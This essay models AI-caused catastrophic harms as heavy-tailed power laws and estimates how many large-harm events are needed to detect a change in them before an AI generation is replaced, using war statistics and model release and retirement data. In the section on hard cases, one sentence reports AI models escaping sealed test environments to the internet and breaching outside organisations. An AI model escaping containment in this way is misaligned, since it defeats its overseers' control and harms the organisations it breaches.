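# Can a generation of AI end before a change in its catastrophic harms is detected?

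## Heavy-tailed harms and why changes in them show late

Most earthquakes, forest fires, riots, terrorist attacks and wars are small, and a few extreme ones do a large part of all the damage. Because the extreme ones are rare, it takes a long time to find out whether the danger from them is rising or falling. If the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) causes follow the same pattern, the conditions that one generation of AI creates may end before enough large harms have occurred to show a change in their size, because developers replace AI systems within months to a few years.

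We can state this question as an inequality after defining a few terms. A *large-harm event* is an event whose harm exceeds a stated threshold, such as 50 deaths or one billion dollars of damage. The *event rate*, $\lambda$, is the expected number of these events per year. A *regime* is a period in which the process that produces the harms, and therefore the distribution of their sizes, stays roughly the same. A regime may correspond to an *AI generation*, which is a set of AI systems that have similar capabilities and are used in similar ways. The *regime lifetime*, $L$, is the time from the start of a regime to its replacement. The *events needed*, $n$, is the number of large-harm events an analyst needs to detect a given change at stated error rates.

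Over its lifetime a regime produces $\lambda L$ large-harm events on average. A change that arrives with the regime will therefore usually still be unproven at the regime's end if

$$\lambda L < n.$$

Suppose large harms occur twice a year, the regime lasts three years and the test requires 40 events. Only about six events will occur before the regime ends. The *detection time* is roughly $n/\lambda = 40/2 = 20$ years, plus any delay before people learn of the events. The inequality applies to improvements as well as deteriorations, and war, the benchmark used below, is a case of possible improvement.

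### Heavy tails

A distribution of sizes has a *heavy tail* when a few extreme events account for much of the total harm. The usual model is the power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds size $x$ is

$$P(\text{size} > x) = (x/x_0)^{-a}$$

for all sizes above the threshold $x_0$. The number $a$ is the *tail exponent*, and a smaller $a$ means more extreme events. (Papers on war often report the exponent of the density instead, which is $a + 1$.) With a threshold of 50 deaths and $a = 1$, half of all large-harm events kill more than 100 people, one in ten kills more than 500, and one in a hundred kills more than 5,000.

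Most people's intuitions come from quantities like height, which behave quite differently from heavy-tailed harms. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines a United States in which heights follow a power law but keep their real average of about 1.7 metres. Some 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as an adult male giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring these people in random order would meet long runs of tiny ones and, rarely, a giant whose height alone shifts the estimate of the average.

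The event rate and the tail exponent can change separately. If $\lambda$ doubles while $a$ stays constant, events of every size become twice as common, and a count of events will eventually show the change. A *tail change* is a change in $a$, and it may not show up at all in a count of events above the threshold. If $a$ falls from 1 to 0.8 while $\lambda$ stays constant, the yearly number of large-harm events stays the same, and the median event rises only from 100 deaths to about 120. But the share of events with more than 5,000 deaths rises from one in 100 to one in 40, and the share with more than 50,000 deaths rises from one in 1,000 to one in 250. The probability that a run of ten events includes at least one above 5,000 deaths rises from 10 to 22 per cent, so most short records will look much the same under either exponent.

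An analyst can just as easily see a change where there is none. The decimals of π can serve as a sample that nobody picked by hand. The first hundred, read in pairs, give 50 percentages (14, 15, 92, 65 and so on). Each percentage can be converted into the death toll that this share of events exceeds when $a = 1$ and the threshold is 50 deaths, so 14 becomes an event with 357 deaths. The first 25 events kill about 3,600 people in total, and the worst kills 500. The next 25 kill about 7,300. Five of them kill more than 500 each, and the worst kills 1,667. An analyst who fits a tail exponent to each batch gets 1.17 for the first and 0.82 for the second, a wider gap than the fall from 1 to 0.8 just described. Yet both batches come from the same distribution, and in samples of this size, chance alone produces a gap at least that wide about one time in five.

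An analyst who announced a new era based on these figures would be raising a *false alarm*. To guard against this, analysts usually compare the new events with a *baseline*, the earlier distribution, and declare a change only if the baseline would seldom produce data so unusual, by convention less than 5 per cent of the time. A stricter standard requires more events before they can declare a change.

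Heavy tails also make many of the tools for detecting change unreliable. Changepoint methods are algorithms that search a series for the dates at which its statistical properties shift. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) tested them on 1,000 artificial series of 600 power-law values, each with exactly one change, in the middle. Most combinations of settings gave the wrong number of changes, and many gave more than ten false ones. One of the two methods that performed best still found numerous changes in series that had none, so the team used the two together.

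### Interstate wars as a benchmark

The great powers have avoided all-out war with one another since the Second World War, a period the historian John Gaddis named the "long peace." Scholars have argued for decades over whether this peace reflects a real change in what produces wars or a run of luck.

Clauset studied the question using the Correlates of War data, which list 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. The largest, the Second World War, caused 16.6 million battle deaths. A power law fits the 51 wars with 7,061 or more battle deaths well, with a density exponent of 1.53 and so a tail exponent $a$ of 0.53. This tail is very heavy, because whenever $a$ is 1 or less, the theoretical average size is infinite and the observed average never settles, however long the record grows.

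Clauset calls a war large if it is in the top quarter by battle deaths, meaning at least 26,625. From 1823 to 1939 there were 19 such wars, or one every 6.2 years. From 1940 to 2003 there were five, or one every 12.8 years. (The Second World War counts in the earlier period because it began in 1939.) The observed rate of large wars fell by about half.

To find out whether luck could explain it, Clauset simulated histories from a stationary process, one whose rules never change. For each history, he kept the 95 real starting dates and drew every war's size at random from the real sizes, with repeats allowed. Because the dates were fixed, the comparison tests only the sizes of wars, not how often they began. About 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the long peace. About 11 per cent contained a stretch comparable to 1914 to 1939, which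 had ten large wars.

This test is lenient towards the luck hypothesis in one respect, because it counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years as a match. A plain count of wars gives that hypothesis less support. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random across the record, five or fewer would have landed in the last 64 years about one time in ten. That probability is suggestive but above the usual 5 per cent threshold, and the calculation doesn't account for people having chosen the dividing line after seeing the data.

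Clauset estimated that the post-war pattern of one large war every 12.8 years would have to continue for about 100 years after 2003 before luck ceased to be a plausible explanation. The estimate comes from simulations in which new wars kept starting at the historical rate, and it marks the point when 95 per cent of the simulated histories had seen more large wars than the post-war pattern would produce. Rough arithmetic shows why this takes so long. At the average rate of the full record, there should have been eight or nine large wars from 1940 to 2003, and there were five. By 2103 the same rate would give about 22, against 13 if the post-war pattern continues, and only around then does the shortfall become too big to put down to chance. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, the shortfall would reach that point only a few decades sooner.

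Clauset had published the analysis a year earlier, in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), and he told Nautilus that the wait would be 100 to 140 years. That estimate uses only the sizes and dates of wars, and he added that a model with more information, such as which states fought, where and why, might shorten the wait somewhat.

Clauset acknowledges that war may still have changed, though he thinks not dramatically, and that the small number of wars weakens any test. He considered adding civil wars, which are about three times as numerous, but decided against it because they have different causes and a different distribution of sizes. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) adds that wars between states end in a negotiated peace far more often than civil wars do, with unclear effects on their size. An analyst can nearly always get more events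 by widening the category, but may then mix largely unrelated processes.

A quiet period is also weak evidence about the danger. If the stationary model is right, the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in a century is 43 per cent, so more than half of all centuries would pass without one. People living in those centuries could not tell from the death tolls of the largest wars whether the risk was low or they had been lucky.

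Other scholars, using other tests and break dates, do find a change. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, sees some evidence of decline from 1947. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, consider 1950 the most likely date of a change. Fagan and colleagues place changes at around 1910 and 1950, before and after the World Wars.

They do not all mean the same kind of change, though. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, uses a different dataset, which covers 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, and reports a change in frequency, with new wars beginning far less often after 1950. The statistician Nils Lid Hjort, writing for the University of Oslo, reports a change in the tail itself, in the same 51 wars to which Clauset had fitted a single power law. He estimates a tail exponent of 0.45 for the 37 wars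 before February 1965 and 0.93 for the 14 from then on. The p-value is 0.007, meaning that if the tail had not changed, a difference this large would appear in fewer than one case in a hundred.

That p-value probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Hjort first searched for the date at which the wars before and after differed most, but the calculation treats the date as if he had fixed it in advance. He also ran two tests that scan the whole series for a change, and neither was significant at the 5 per cent level, although one came close with a p-value of 0.06. With 51 wars over 180 years, it seems competent statisticians could disagree about whether the tail exponent doubled.

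The researchers could at least argue about a change in war, because Hjort had 38 years of wars after his break date and Spagat and colleagues had about 60. The post-war order has now lasted some eighty years and may last long enough for the evidence to settle the matter, but an AI generation lasts months to a few years and may end first. At the post-war rate, three years bring on average a quarter of one large war. AI systems might cause large harms much more often than states start large wars, and a high $\lambda$ can make up for a short $L$. But Clauset's test needs about 160 years of wars, counted from 1940, to distinguish a halved rate of large wars from chance. For a change of similar size to show within a three-year generation, large harms would have to occur more than fifty times as often as large wars do.

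## What counts as a regime, and how long an AI generation lasts

That comparison assumed a three-year generation, but the true length depends on what counts as a generation's end. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4 in March 2023. A rival overtook it within a year, OpenAI kept the model's first version in service for three years, and people still use chatbots for much of what they first used GPT-4 for. Each of these spans could serve as $L$ in the inequality $\lambda L < n$, and each would give a different answer.

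### Five endings

"The end of a generation" can mean any of five things:

- *Loss of the lead.* A newer model scores higher on tests of capability.
- *A jump in capability.* New models can do much that older ones could not.
- *A fall in use.* People move to other models.
- *Withdrawal from service.* The developer switches the model off.
- *A change in how AI causes harm.* Harms come about by a different route, or a single event can spread much further than before.

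In the statistical sense, a regime ends only when the way AI causes harm changes. The size of a harm depends on what the systems can do, what people use them for, what they can access (such as other computers or bank accounts), and how well safeguards and defenders restrain them. While these conditions stay roughly constant, large-harm events all come from the same distribution, whichever model caused them, and an analyst can pool them. Once the conditions change enough to move the tail exponent $a$, the old events no longer reflect the current risk, and the analyst has to restart the count. How much change is enough depends on what the analyst wants to detect. Someone looking for a fall in $a$ from 1 to 0.8 can ignore a drift from 1 to 0.98.

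Loss of the lead is the weakest proxy for such a change, since a model can do as much damage after a rival overtakes it as before. A fall in use lowers the rate of harmful events but may not change their size. Withdrawing a model removes one source of harm, but its users may move to a similar model. A jump in capability is the best proxy because capability is one of the conditions, though a model that gets much better at mathematics may not change the scale of fraud.

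Analysts need proxies because the direct evidence, a shift in the sizes of large harms, comes too late. They have to judge from the mechanism, by asking whether anything has changed that should make the worst events larger or smaller. An analyst can therefore pick the $L$ that suits a conclusion, choosing the shortest to show that detection is hopeless or the longest to reassure.

### Hard cases

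Suppose criminals use a chatbot to write fraudulent emails and switch to its successor on its release day. If each fraud brings in about as much money as before, the regime continues, and frauds committed with either model belong in one sample. An analyst who started a new sample at every release would discard usable evidence. A newer model may even be less dangerous in some respects. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), that model was much less capable at cybersecurity tasks than the Opus models Anthropic already offered. But a regime can also end while the type of crime stays the same. If the successor can hold thousands of tailored conversations at once and empty the accounts of a whole bank's customers, the largest frauds become far larger.

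In the opposite case, the model stays the same while its surroundings change. A model that only answers questions does harm through the person who reads the answers. Once someone gives it a web browser and permission to run commands, it can act by itself, and one mistake can repeat across many computers. The usual ways of timing a generation would miss this change, because nobody has released or retired a model. The danger is real. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* mentions several incidents in which AI models reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed off, and breached outside organisations.

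Safeguards can also split one model into two regimes. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same model. Mythos has fewer safeguards for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and only approved organisations can use it. Earlier that year, the US government restricted access to their predecessors, then lifted the limits on Fable 5 after Anthropic added filters that block more cybersecurity tasks. For anyone counting harms from Fable 5, the conditions changed twice without a new model.

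Then there are open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that it learned in training, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model for as long as they like. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many capability tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on this index. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with open weights in April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly above the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5. When OpenAI withdraws GPT-5, then, people will still be able to download a model of about the same measured ability. (The match may flatter the open model, since Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.)

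An old model can nevertheless become less dangerous as defences against it improve. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's partners had been using that model to find and fix bugs. A criminal who attacks the repaired software with an older open-weight model will have fewer vulnerabilities to exploit. But attackers with the same capability as Anthropic's partners could just as well make the worst attacks larger, so the spike is evidence that conditions changed in 2026, but not of whether extreme harms became more or less likely.

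The hardest case is also the normal one: several generations in use at once. In mid-October 2026, Anthropic alone had 15 Claude models in full service. If two generations have different tail exponents, and the newer one causes a share $s$ of all large-harm events, the sizes follow a mixture:

$$P(\text{size} > x) = (1-s)\,(x/x_0)^{-a_{\text{old}}} + s\,(x/x_0)^{-a_{\text{new}}}.$$

In the earlier example, a fall in $a$ from 1 to 0.8 raised the share of events above 5,000 deaths from one in 100 to one in 40. When the new generation causes only a quarter of all events, that share is one in 73, but the new generation already causes more than half of the events above 50,000 deaths. The generation with the heaviest tail causes most of the largest events even when it causes a minority of all events, so a safer new generation can't make the worst harms much rarer until people stop using the old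 one.

Overlap also reduces the evidence that each generation leaves behind. Suppose a company releases a new generation every six months and keeps each in service for 18 months. Three generations are then in service at any time, and on average each causes a third of the harms. Over its 18 months, a generation therefore produces only as many events as all the company's models together produce in six. If the generations have different tails, the length that belongs in $\lambda L$ is not the service life but

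$$L_{\text{eff}} = \int s(t)\,dt,$$

which adds up the generation's share of events over the whole time it is in use. Because the shares always sum to one, this length averages out at the interval between generations, however long each stays in service. If the generations all have the same tail, they belong to one regime and every event counts.

### Lead times and capability jumps

By the shortest measure, a generation lasts only as long as one model stays in first place. Epoch AI measured how long each model held the highest score on its index. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it at the end of February 2024. From then until June 2026, seventeen models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest lead in that period was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

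Things change more slowly than the figure of seven weeks suggests. Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, and it acknowledges that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. For example, GPT-5 lost the lead after 61 days, when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, a more expensive version of the same model. GPT-5 Pro scored 150.5 and GPT-5 scored 150.0, but the margin of error on each score spans nine or ten points. It would be odd to treat that release as the end of the process behind catastrophic harms. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the recent jumps between leaders as faster but smaller than those in the time of GPT-4 and the first reasoning models.

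Larger jumps should be a better guide, but someone has to decide how large. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, finds that estimated capability has risen roughly in a straight line over time. A straight line has no natural breaks, so the length of a generation depends on the step size chosen. The step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, about 8 points, took eight and a half months. The 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took 29 months. In its comparison of those two models, Epoch AI cautions that there is no single, objective measure of long-term AI improvement.

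Company usage doesn't settle what counts as a generation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* presents GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the start of a new generation. Two months later, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would generally retire models "two generations back" and would remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT because GPT-6.2 was arriving. By that count, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 seem to be separate generations, although they are less than three months apart.

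METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by its *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days over the full series since 2019. Both figures need some caution because METR made a correction in March 2026 that cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May it also warned that measurements above 16 hours, a range Claude Mythos Preview had already reached, are unreliable with its current tasks. A doubled horizon also may not mean doubled harm, because nobody has established how the size of the worst events grows with the length of tasks a system can finish.

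### Service lives

Withdrawal is easier to date, because the companies publish the day on which a model stops accepting requests. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's *Deprecations* give these days for the API, the interface through which other software uses a model. Subtracting the release dates gives the service lives:

| Model | Released | Withdrawn | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
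| GPT-5-Codex | September 2025 | July 2026 | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 (planned) | 14 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 16 |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
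| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | March 2026 | 36 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | June 2023 | October 2026 (planned) | 40 |

These lives are much longer than the leads. GPT-5 will have spent about seven-eighths of its time in service after losing first place.

They also appear to be getting shorter. The retired Claude models from 2024 lasted between 12 and 25 months, and those from 2025 lasted 12 or 13. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model released in 2025 could only have been retired by now if its life was short. Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, was still in full service a year later, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had no shutdown date at the start of December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Anthropic seems to promise at least a year. For example, it says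 it won't retire Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, before 9 November 2027.

Withdrawal is often incomplete. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, and OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights of its retired models. A retired model's name can also stay in use. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that, from 1 December 2026, Google sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. Software that requests the old model keeps working but uses the new one, so an incident record that names only "Gemini 2.5 Pro" could refer to either model.

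Companies set withdrawal dates according to their need for computing capacity. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones, and OpenAI gave a similar reason for dropping GPT-5.6. A withdrawal date is therefore poor evidence that the harms have changed.

Model turnover has stayed fast since October 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, three days after shutting down o3-mini and o4-mini. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models from four companies between 9 and 18 November, including Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and three versions of Google's Gemini 4. OpenAI planned to switch off GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December and to remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December.

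Companies could choose to slow this down. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower development of the most advanced models, the company took about two months to release the next version of Fable and tested it for longer than before. But its research product lead, Dianne Penn, told reporters that "pacing is not like pausing." Two months is also only a week or two longer than the median lead.

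### The decline in use

People gradually stop using a model between the day a rival overtakes it and the day its developer switches it off. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, measured this decline among scientists. She collected 108,514 papers that cite at least one of 62 large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text, and used another AI model to identify the papers that had used an LLM in the research, about 22,500 in all, rather than only mentioning one. She defined a model's *lifespan* as the time its yearly use stays at or above half its peak.

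To estimate it, she fitted a parabola to each model's yearly counts and read off the peak and the two points at half its height. This worked for 57 of the 62 models. The other five had no such peak, in some cases because their use was still rising. With each later year of release, the time to the peak was 27 per cent shorter and the lifespan was 23 per cent shorter. Models from 2019 reached their peak after 4.0 years on average, and models from 2023 after 1.5. Neither model size nor whether the weights were open explained the trend.

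A lifespan that falls by 23 per cent a year is about a third of its original length after four years. A rough calculation from Trišović's curves for each release year suggests that models from 2019 stayed above half their peak for five to six years and models from 2023 for about two. If the trend has continued, a model released in 2026 would last about one year, but the study has no data on models released after 2023.

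The figures for the 2023 models are unreliable because those models have only three yearly counts, for 2023, 2024 and 2025. A parabola can pass exactly through any three points, so a good fit is not evidence that the curve is right. Trišović repeated the analysis without the models that had the shortest records, and the trend became only modestly weaker. The trend probably isn't an artefact of the newest models, although its exact rate may be.

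Inferring deployment from scientific use is less certain. Papers often appear long after the research, which makes a model's use seem to last longer than it did. But scientists may stop citing a model once it becomes a standard tool, which makes its use seem to end too early. Lifespan is also measured relative to each model's own peak, so a very popular model can reach the end of its lifespan with more users than a minor model ever had. The event rate depends more on the absolute number of users.

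The people most likely to cause large harms may also behave differently from scientists. One user who complained about the retirement of GPT-5.6 called it the only model still usable for cybersecurity research. That user may well have had legitimate reasons, but a criminal who finds new models' safeguards too strict has the same motive to keep using an old one. General use of a model could then fall much faster than its harmful use.

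### Three values of L

None of these clocks measures a regime directly, and they differ by more than a factor of twenty:

| What ends | Clock | Length | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead | GPT-4 (Epoch AI) | 352 days | A single, exceptional case |
| The lead | Median of later leaders (Epoch AI) | About 7 weeks | Includes differences within the margin of error |
| A capability step | 8 points on the ECI (Epoch AI) | 8.5 months | The size of the step is a choice |
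| A capability step | Doubling of the time horizon (METR) | 89 days since 2024, 196 days since 2019 | Unreliable above 16 hours |
| Use by scientists | Time above half of peak (Trišović) | 5 to 6 years for 2019 models, about 2 for 2023 models | Research papers only |
| Service | Release to API shutdown (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 10 to 40 months | Similar models remain available |

The short value of $L$, seven weeks, assumes that every new leading model changes how AI causes harm and takes over all harmful uses on the day of its release. Both assumptions are almost certainly false, since a new model can lead by only half a point and models stay in service for a year or more. Seven weeks is useful mainly as a lower limit, because a change that analysts could detect in that time would be detectable under any reasonable definition of a generation.

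The middle value is about a year. It assumes that the conditions change with each substantial step in capability, and that harmful use moves to new models about as fast as ordinary use does. An 8-point step takes a little less than a year, and recent Claude models have stayed in service for a little more than a year. Because generations overlap, the interval between steps is the better estimate, so a year may be slightly too long. For harms that depend closely on what the best models can do, such as cyberattacks, a year is probably the most realistic of the three values.

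The long value is several years, with five as a working figure. It assumes that the sizes of harms depend on how people use AI, and that successive models used in the same way have about the same tail in their distribution of harms. Anthropic writes that, for many developers, the era of *agentic* AI, in which models plan and act with tools, began with Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. These models came out between June 2024 and February 2025, and that way of using AI has already outlasted all three. Open-weight models are also a reason for a long value, because nobody can withdraw them. The assumption fails if a jump in capability makes the worst events much larger while people use AI in the same way.

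If detecting a change takes 40 events, as in the earlier example, large harms would have to occur about 300 times a year for a change to show within seven weeks. The rate would have to be 40 a year for a change to show within a one-year regime, and eight a year within a five-year regime.

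## How many large harms it takes to detect a tail change

The figure of 40 events was a placeholder. The number needed depends mainly on how far the tail exponent moves. Thirteen events can be enough to detect a halving, but detecting a 10% fall takes more than 500. These numbers are optimistic because they hold only if sizes follow a power law exactly, events are independent, and the analyst already knows the old exponent.

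### From sizes to an exponent

Taking logarithms makes a heavy tail manageable. If $X$ is the size of a large-harm event, the power law implies

$$P\left(\ln(X/x_0) > y\right) = e^{-ay},$$

so the natural logarithm of size over threshold has an exponential distribution with rate $a$ and an average of $1/a$. The average of the raw sizes may never settle, but the average of their logarithms always does as events accumulate. An analyst can therefore estimate the exponent by dividing the number of events by the sum of the logarithms:

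$$\hat a = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln(x_i/x_0)}.$$

Suppose five events kill 60, 75, 100, 150 and 1,000 people, and the threshold is 50. The estimate is 0.93. If the worst event had killed 10,000, the estimate would be 0.65. The logarithm limits the effect of a very large event, but one event in five can still change the estimate substantially.

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives the standard error of this estimate, which is $a/\sqrt{n}$ in terms of the tail exponent. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the error from the likelihood, which measures how well each possible exponent fits the data. The likelihood peaks at the best estimate, and the width of the peak gives the error. The relative error is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ whatever the exponent, or 20 per cent with 25 events and 10 per cent with 100. The two batches of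 25 events from the decimals of π gave exponents of 1.17 and 0.82, each within one standard error of the true value of 1.

Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of events, halving it takes four times as many events. *Linear Regression for Power Law Distribution Fitting* (2023) recommends at least $400a^2$ events for most estimates to fall within 0.1 of the true exponent, which is 400 events when $a = 1$. By the error formula, about 95 per cent of estimates would then be that close. Detecting a large change takes less precision, and so fewer events.

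### The formula for n

Let the old exponent be $a_0$ and the new one $a_1$. The logarithm of the estimate, $\ln \hat a$, varies around the logarithm of the true exponent with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and is roughly normally distributed once there are a few dozen events.

Suppose the analyst is looking for a fall in the exponent and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. A normal variable is more than 1.645 standard deviations below its average 5 per cent of the time, so the analyst should declare a change when $\ln \hat a$ is more than $1.645/\sqrt{n}$ below $\ln a_0$.

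The test also needs enough *power*, which is the probability of detecting a change that is real. For 80 per cent power, the new average of $\ln \hat a$ must lie another 0.842 standard deviations beyond the alarm line. The distance between the old and new averages must therefore be at least $(1.645 + 0.842)/\sqrt{n}$. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{6.18}{\left(\ln(a_1/a_0)\right)^2}.$$

If the exponent falls from 1 to 0.7, $\ln 0.7$ is $-0.357$ and its square is 0.127, so $n$ is about 49. For a fall from 1 to 0.5, the square is 0.480 and $n$ is about 13. Only the ratio of the exponents matters, so a fall from 2 to 1 also takes about 13 events. The placeholder of 40 corresponds to a fall from 1 to about 0.67.

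Even the smaller changes make very large events much more common. When the exponent falls from 1 to 0.7, the share of events more than 1,000 times the threshold rises from one in 1,000 to one in 126, yet the fall takes 49 events to detect. A fall to 0.8 multiplies that share by four and takes 124 events to detect.

These numbers apply to a modest standard of proof. For a 1 per cent risk of a false alarm and 90 per cent power, 6.18 becomes 13.0, and an analyst needs about 102 events to detect the fall to 0.7 and 27 to detect the fall to 0.5. Testing again after each new event also raises the number of events needed, because every test is another chance of a false alarm.

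Clauset and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a reliable estimate needs about 50 events. They say this gives exponents accurate to about 1 per cent in their examples, but that figure can only describe the average bias. By their formula, a single estimate of $a$ from 50 events has a standard error of 14 per cent.

### Small samples

With only a dozen events, the normal approximation is rough, and the analyst should use the exact distribution. The sum of $n$ independent exponential variables with the same rate follows a gamma distribution, which is noticeably skewed when $n$ is small. With 13 events, the normal approximation would make the alarm threshold too strict. The risk of a false alarm would be 3 per cent instead of the intended 5, and the probability of detecting a halved exponent would be 77 per cent, compared with 82 per cent under the exact threshold.

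The sample sizes hardly change under the exact calculation, which still gives 13 events for the fall to 0.5 and 47 or 48 for the fall to 0.7. Detecting an improvement takes slightly more events than the formula gives, with 15 needed for a doubling of the exponent.

Small samples also make the danger look smaller than it is, because the simple estimate $\hat a$ is on average too high by a factor of $n/(n-1)$, or about 8 per cent too high with 13 events and 25 per cent with five. *Linear Regression for Power Law Distribution Fitting* describes a correction for this bias, which lowers the estimate for the five events above from 0.93 to 0.74.

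### The thin baseline

So far the old exponent was a known number. In practice an analyst has to estimate it from $m$ earlier events, and that estimate has its own relative error of about $1/\sqrt{m}$. The two errors add up, and the condition for detection becomes

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m} \le \frac{\left(\ln(a_1/a_0)\right)^2}{6.18}.$$

Later events can shrink only the first term, $1/n$. For the fall in the exponent from 1 to 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.021. With 20 earlier events, $1/m$ is 0.05, so no number of later events can satisfy the condition. Even with unlimited later events, the test would detect the fall less than half the time. For the fall to 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.078. Subtracting 0.05 leaves 0.028 for $1/n$, so the analyst needs about 36 later events, nearly three times as many as with a known baseline.

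| Exponent falls from 1 to | Share of events above 1,000 times the threshold | Later events needed if the old exponent is known | With 100 earlier events | With 20 earlier events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 500 | 557 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 0.8 | 1 in 250 | 124 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 0.7 | 1 in 126 | 49 | 95 | No number is enough |
| 0.6 | 1 in 63 | 24 | 31 | No number is enough |
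| 0.5 | 1 in 32 | 13 | 15 | 36 |

Hjort compared 37 wars before his break date with 14 after it, and his estimates imply that the exponent roughly doubled. By the formula, detecting an exact doubling with 37 earlier wars takes about 20 later ones. Nearly two centuries of wars are therefore slightly too few to detect a doubling, and far too few to detect a change of a third.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, prove a similar but more general limit for changes in an average. If the average shifts by less than about one over the square root of the number of observations before the shift, no method can detect it reliably, however much data arrives afterwards. This applies to tail changes because a fall in $a$ raises the average log size. The result leaves out constants, so it supports the square-root rule but doesn't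 give a number of events.

A run of short regimes makes the baseline problem much worse than a single change would. Suppose each regime produces the same number of large-harm events and the only usable baseline is the regime before. To meet the condition, each regime must then produce twice as many events as would be needed with a known baseline, which is 97 for the fall to 0.7 and 26 for the fall to 0.5. If regimes last a year, detecting the fall to 0.7 takes 97 large harms a year for two years running. With eight events per regime, only a fall from 1 to about 0.3 would be likely to be detected, and after such a fall one event in eight would exceed 1,000 times the threshold.

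The analyst could pool events from several earlier regimes to get a larger baseline, but this works only if those regimes had the same tail. If they didn't, the pooled events describe an average of different tails, and the new regime may differ from that average no more than regimes usually differ from each other. Measuring how much they usually differ requires a good estimate of the tail exponent in each of several regimes, and short regimes produce too few events for that.

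### Tests that statisticians use

Statisticians have developed tests for a change in the *tail index*, which is the tail exponent or, in some papers, its reciprocal. *Change-point tests for the tail parameter* (2020) traces the theory to a 2001 paper by Quintos, Fan and Phillips, which, like most later work, used the estimate $\hat a$ described above. These tests don't require knowing when the change happened. They are mostly meant for financial markets, where a new observation arrives every trading day, so the papers use large samples.

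Kim and Lee (2009), in *Test for tail index change in stationary time series*, simulated series of 1,000 and 3,000 observations. In one set of simulations, the tail exponent fell from 3 to 1. When it fell halfway through 1,000 observations, the test detected the change 44 per cent of the time using the 10 largest values and 99 per cent of the time using the 20 largest. When it fell a quarter of the way through, the test detected the change only 15 per cent of the time using the 20 largest values and 71 per cent of the time using the 50 largest. An early change is harder to detect because it leaves a short baseline. Nearly all the largest values fall in the last three-quarters of the series, but three-quarters of them would be expected there even without a change.

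The result with twenty values gives little reason to expect that a change in large harms would be detected quickly. The exponent fell to a third of its old value, a change so large that the formula requires only about five events to detect it when the baseline is known. The test also used all 1,000 observations. The best-performing version ignores the sizes of the extreme values and checks only whether they bunch in one part of the series, but a list of large harms has no equivalent of the 980 ordinary days. A higher event rate with the same exponent would also cause bunching and trigger the test.

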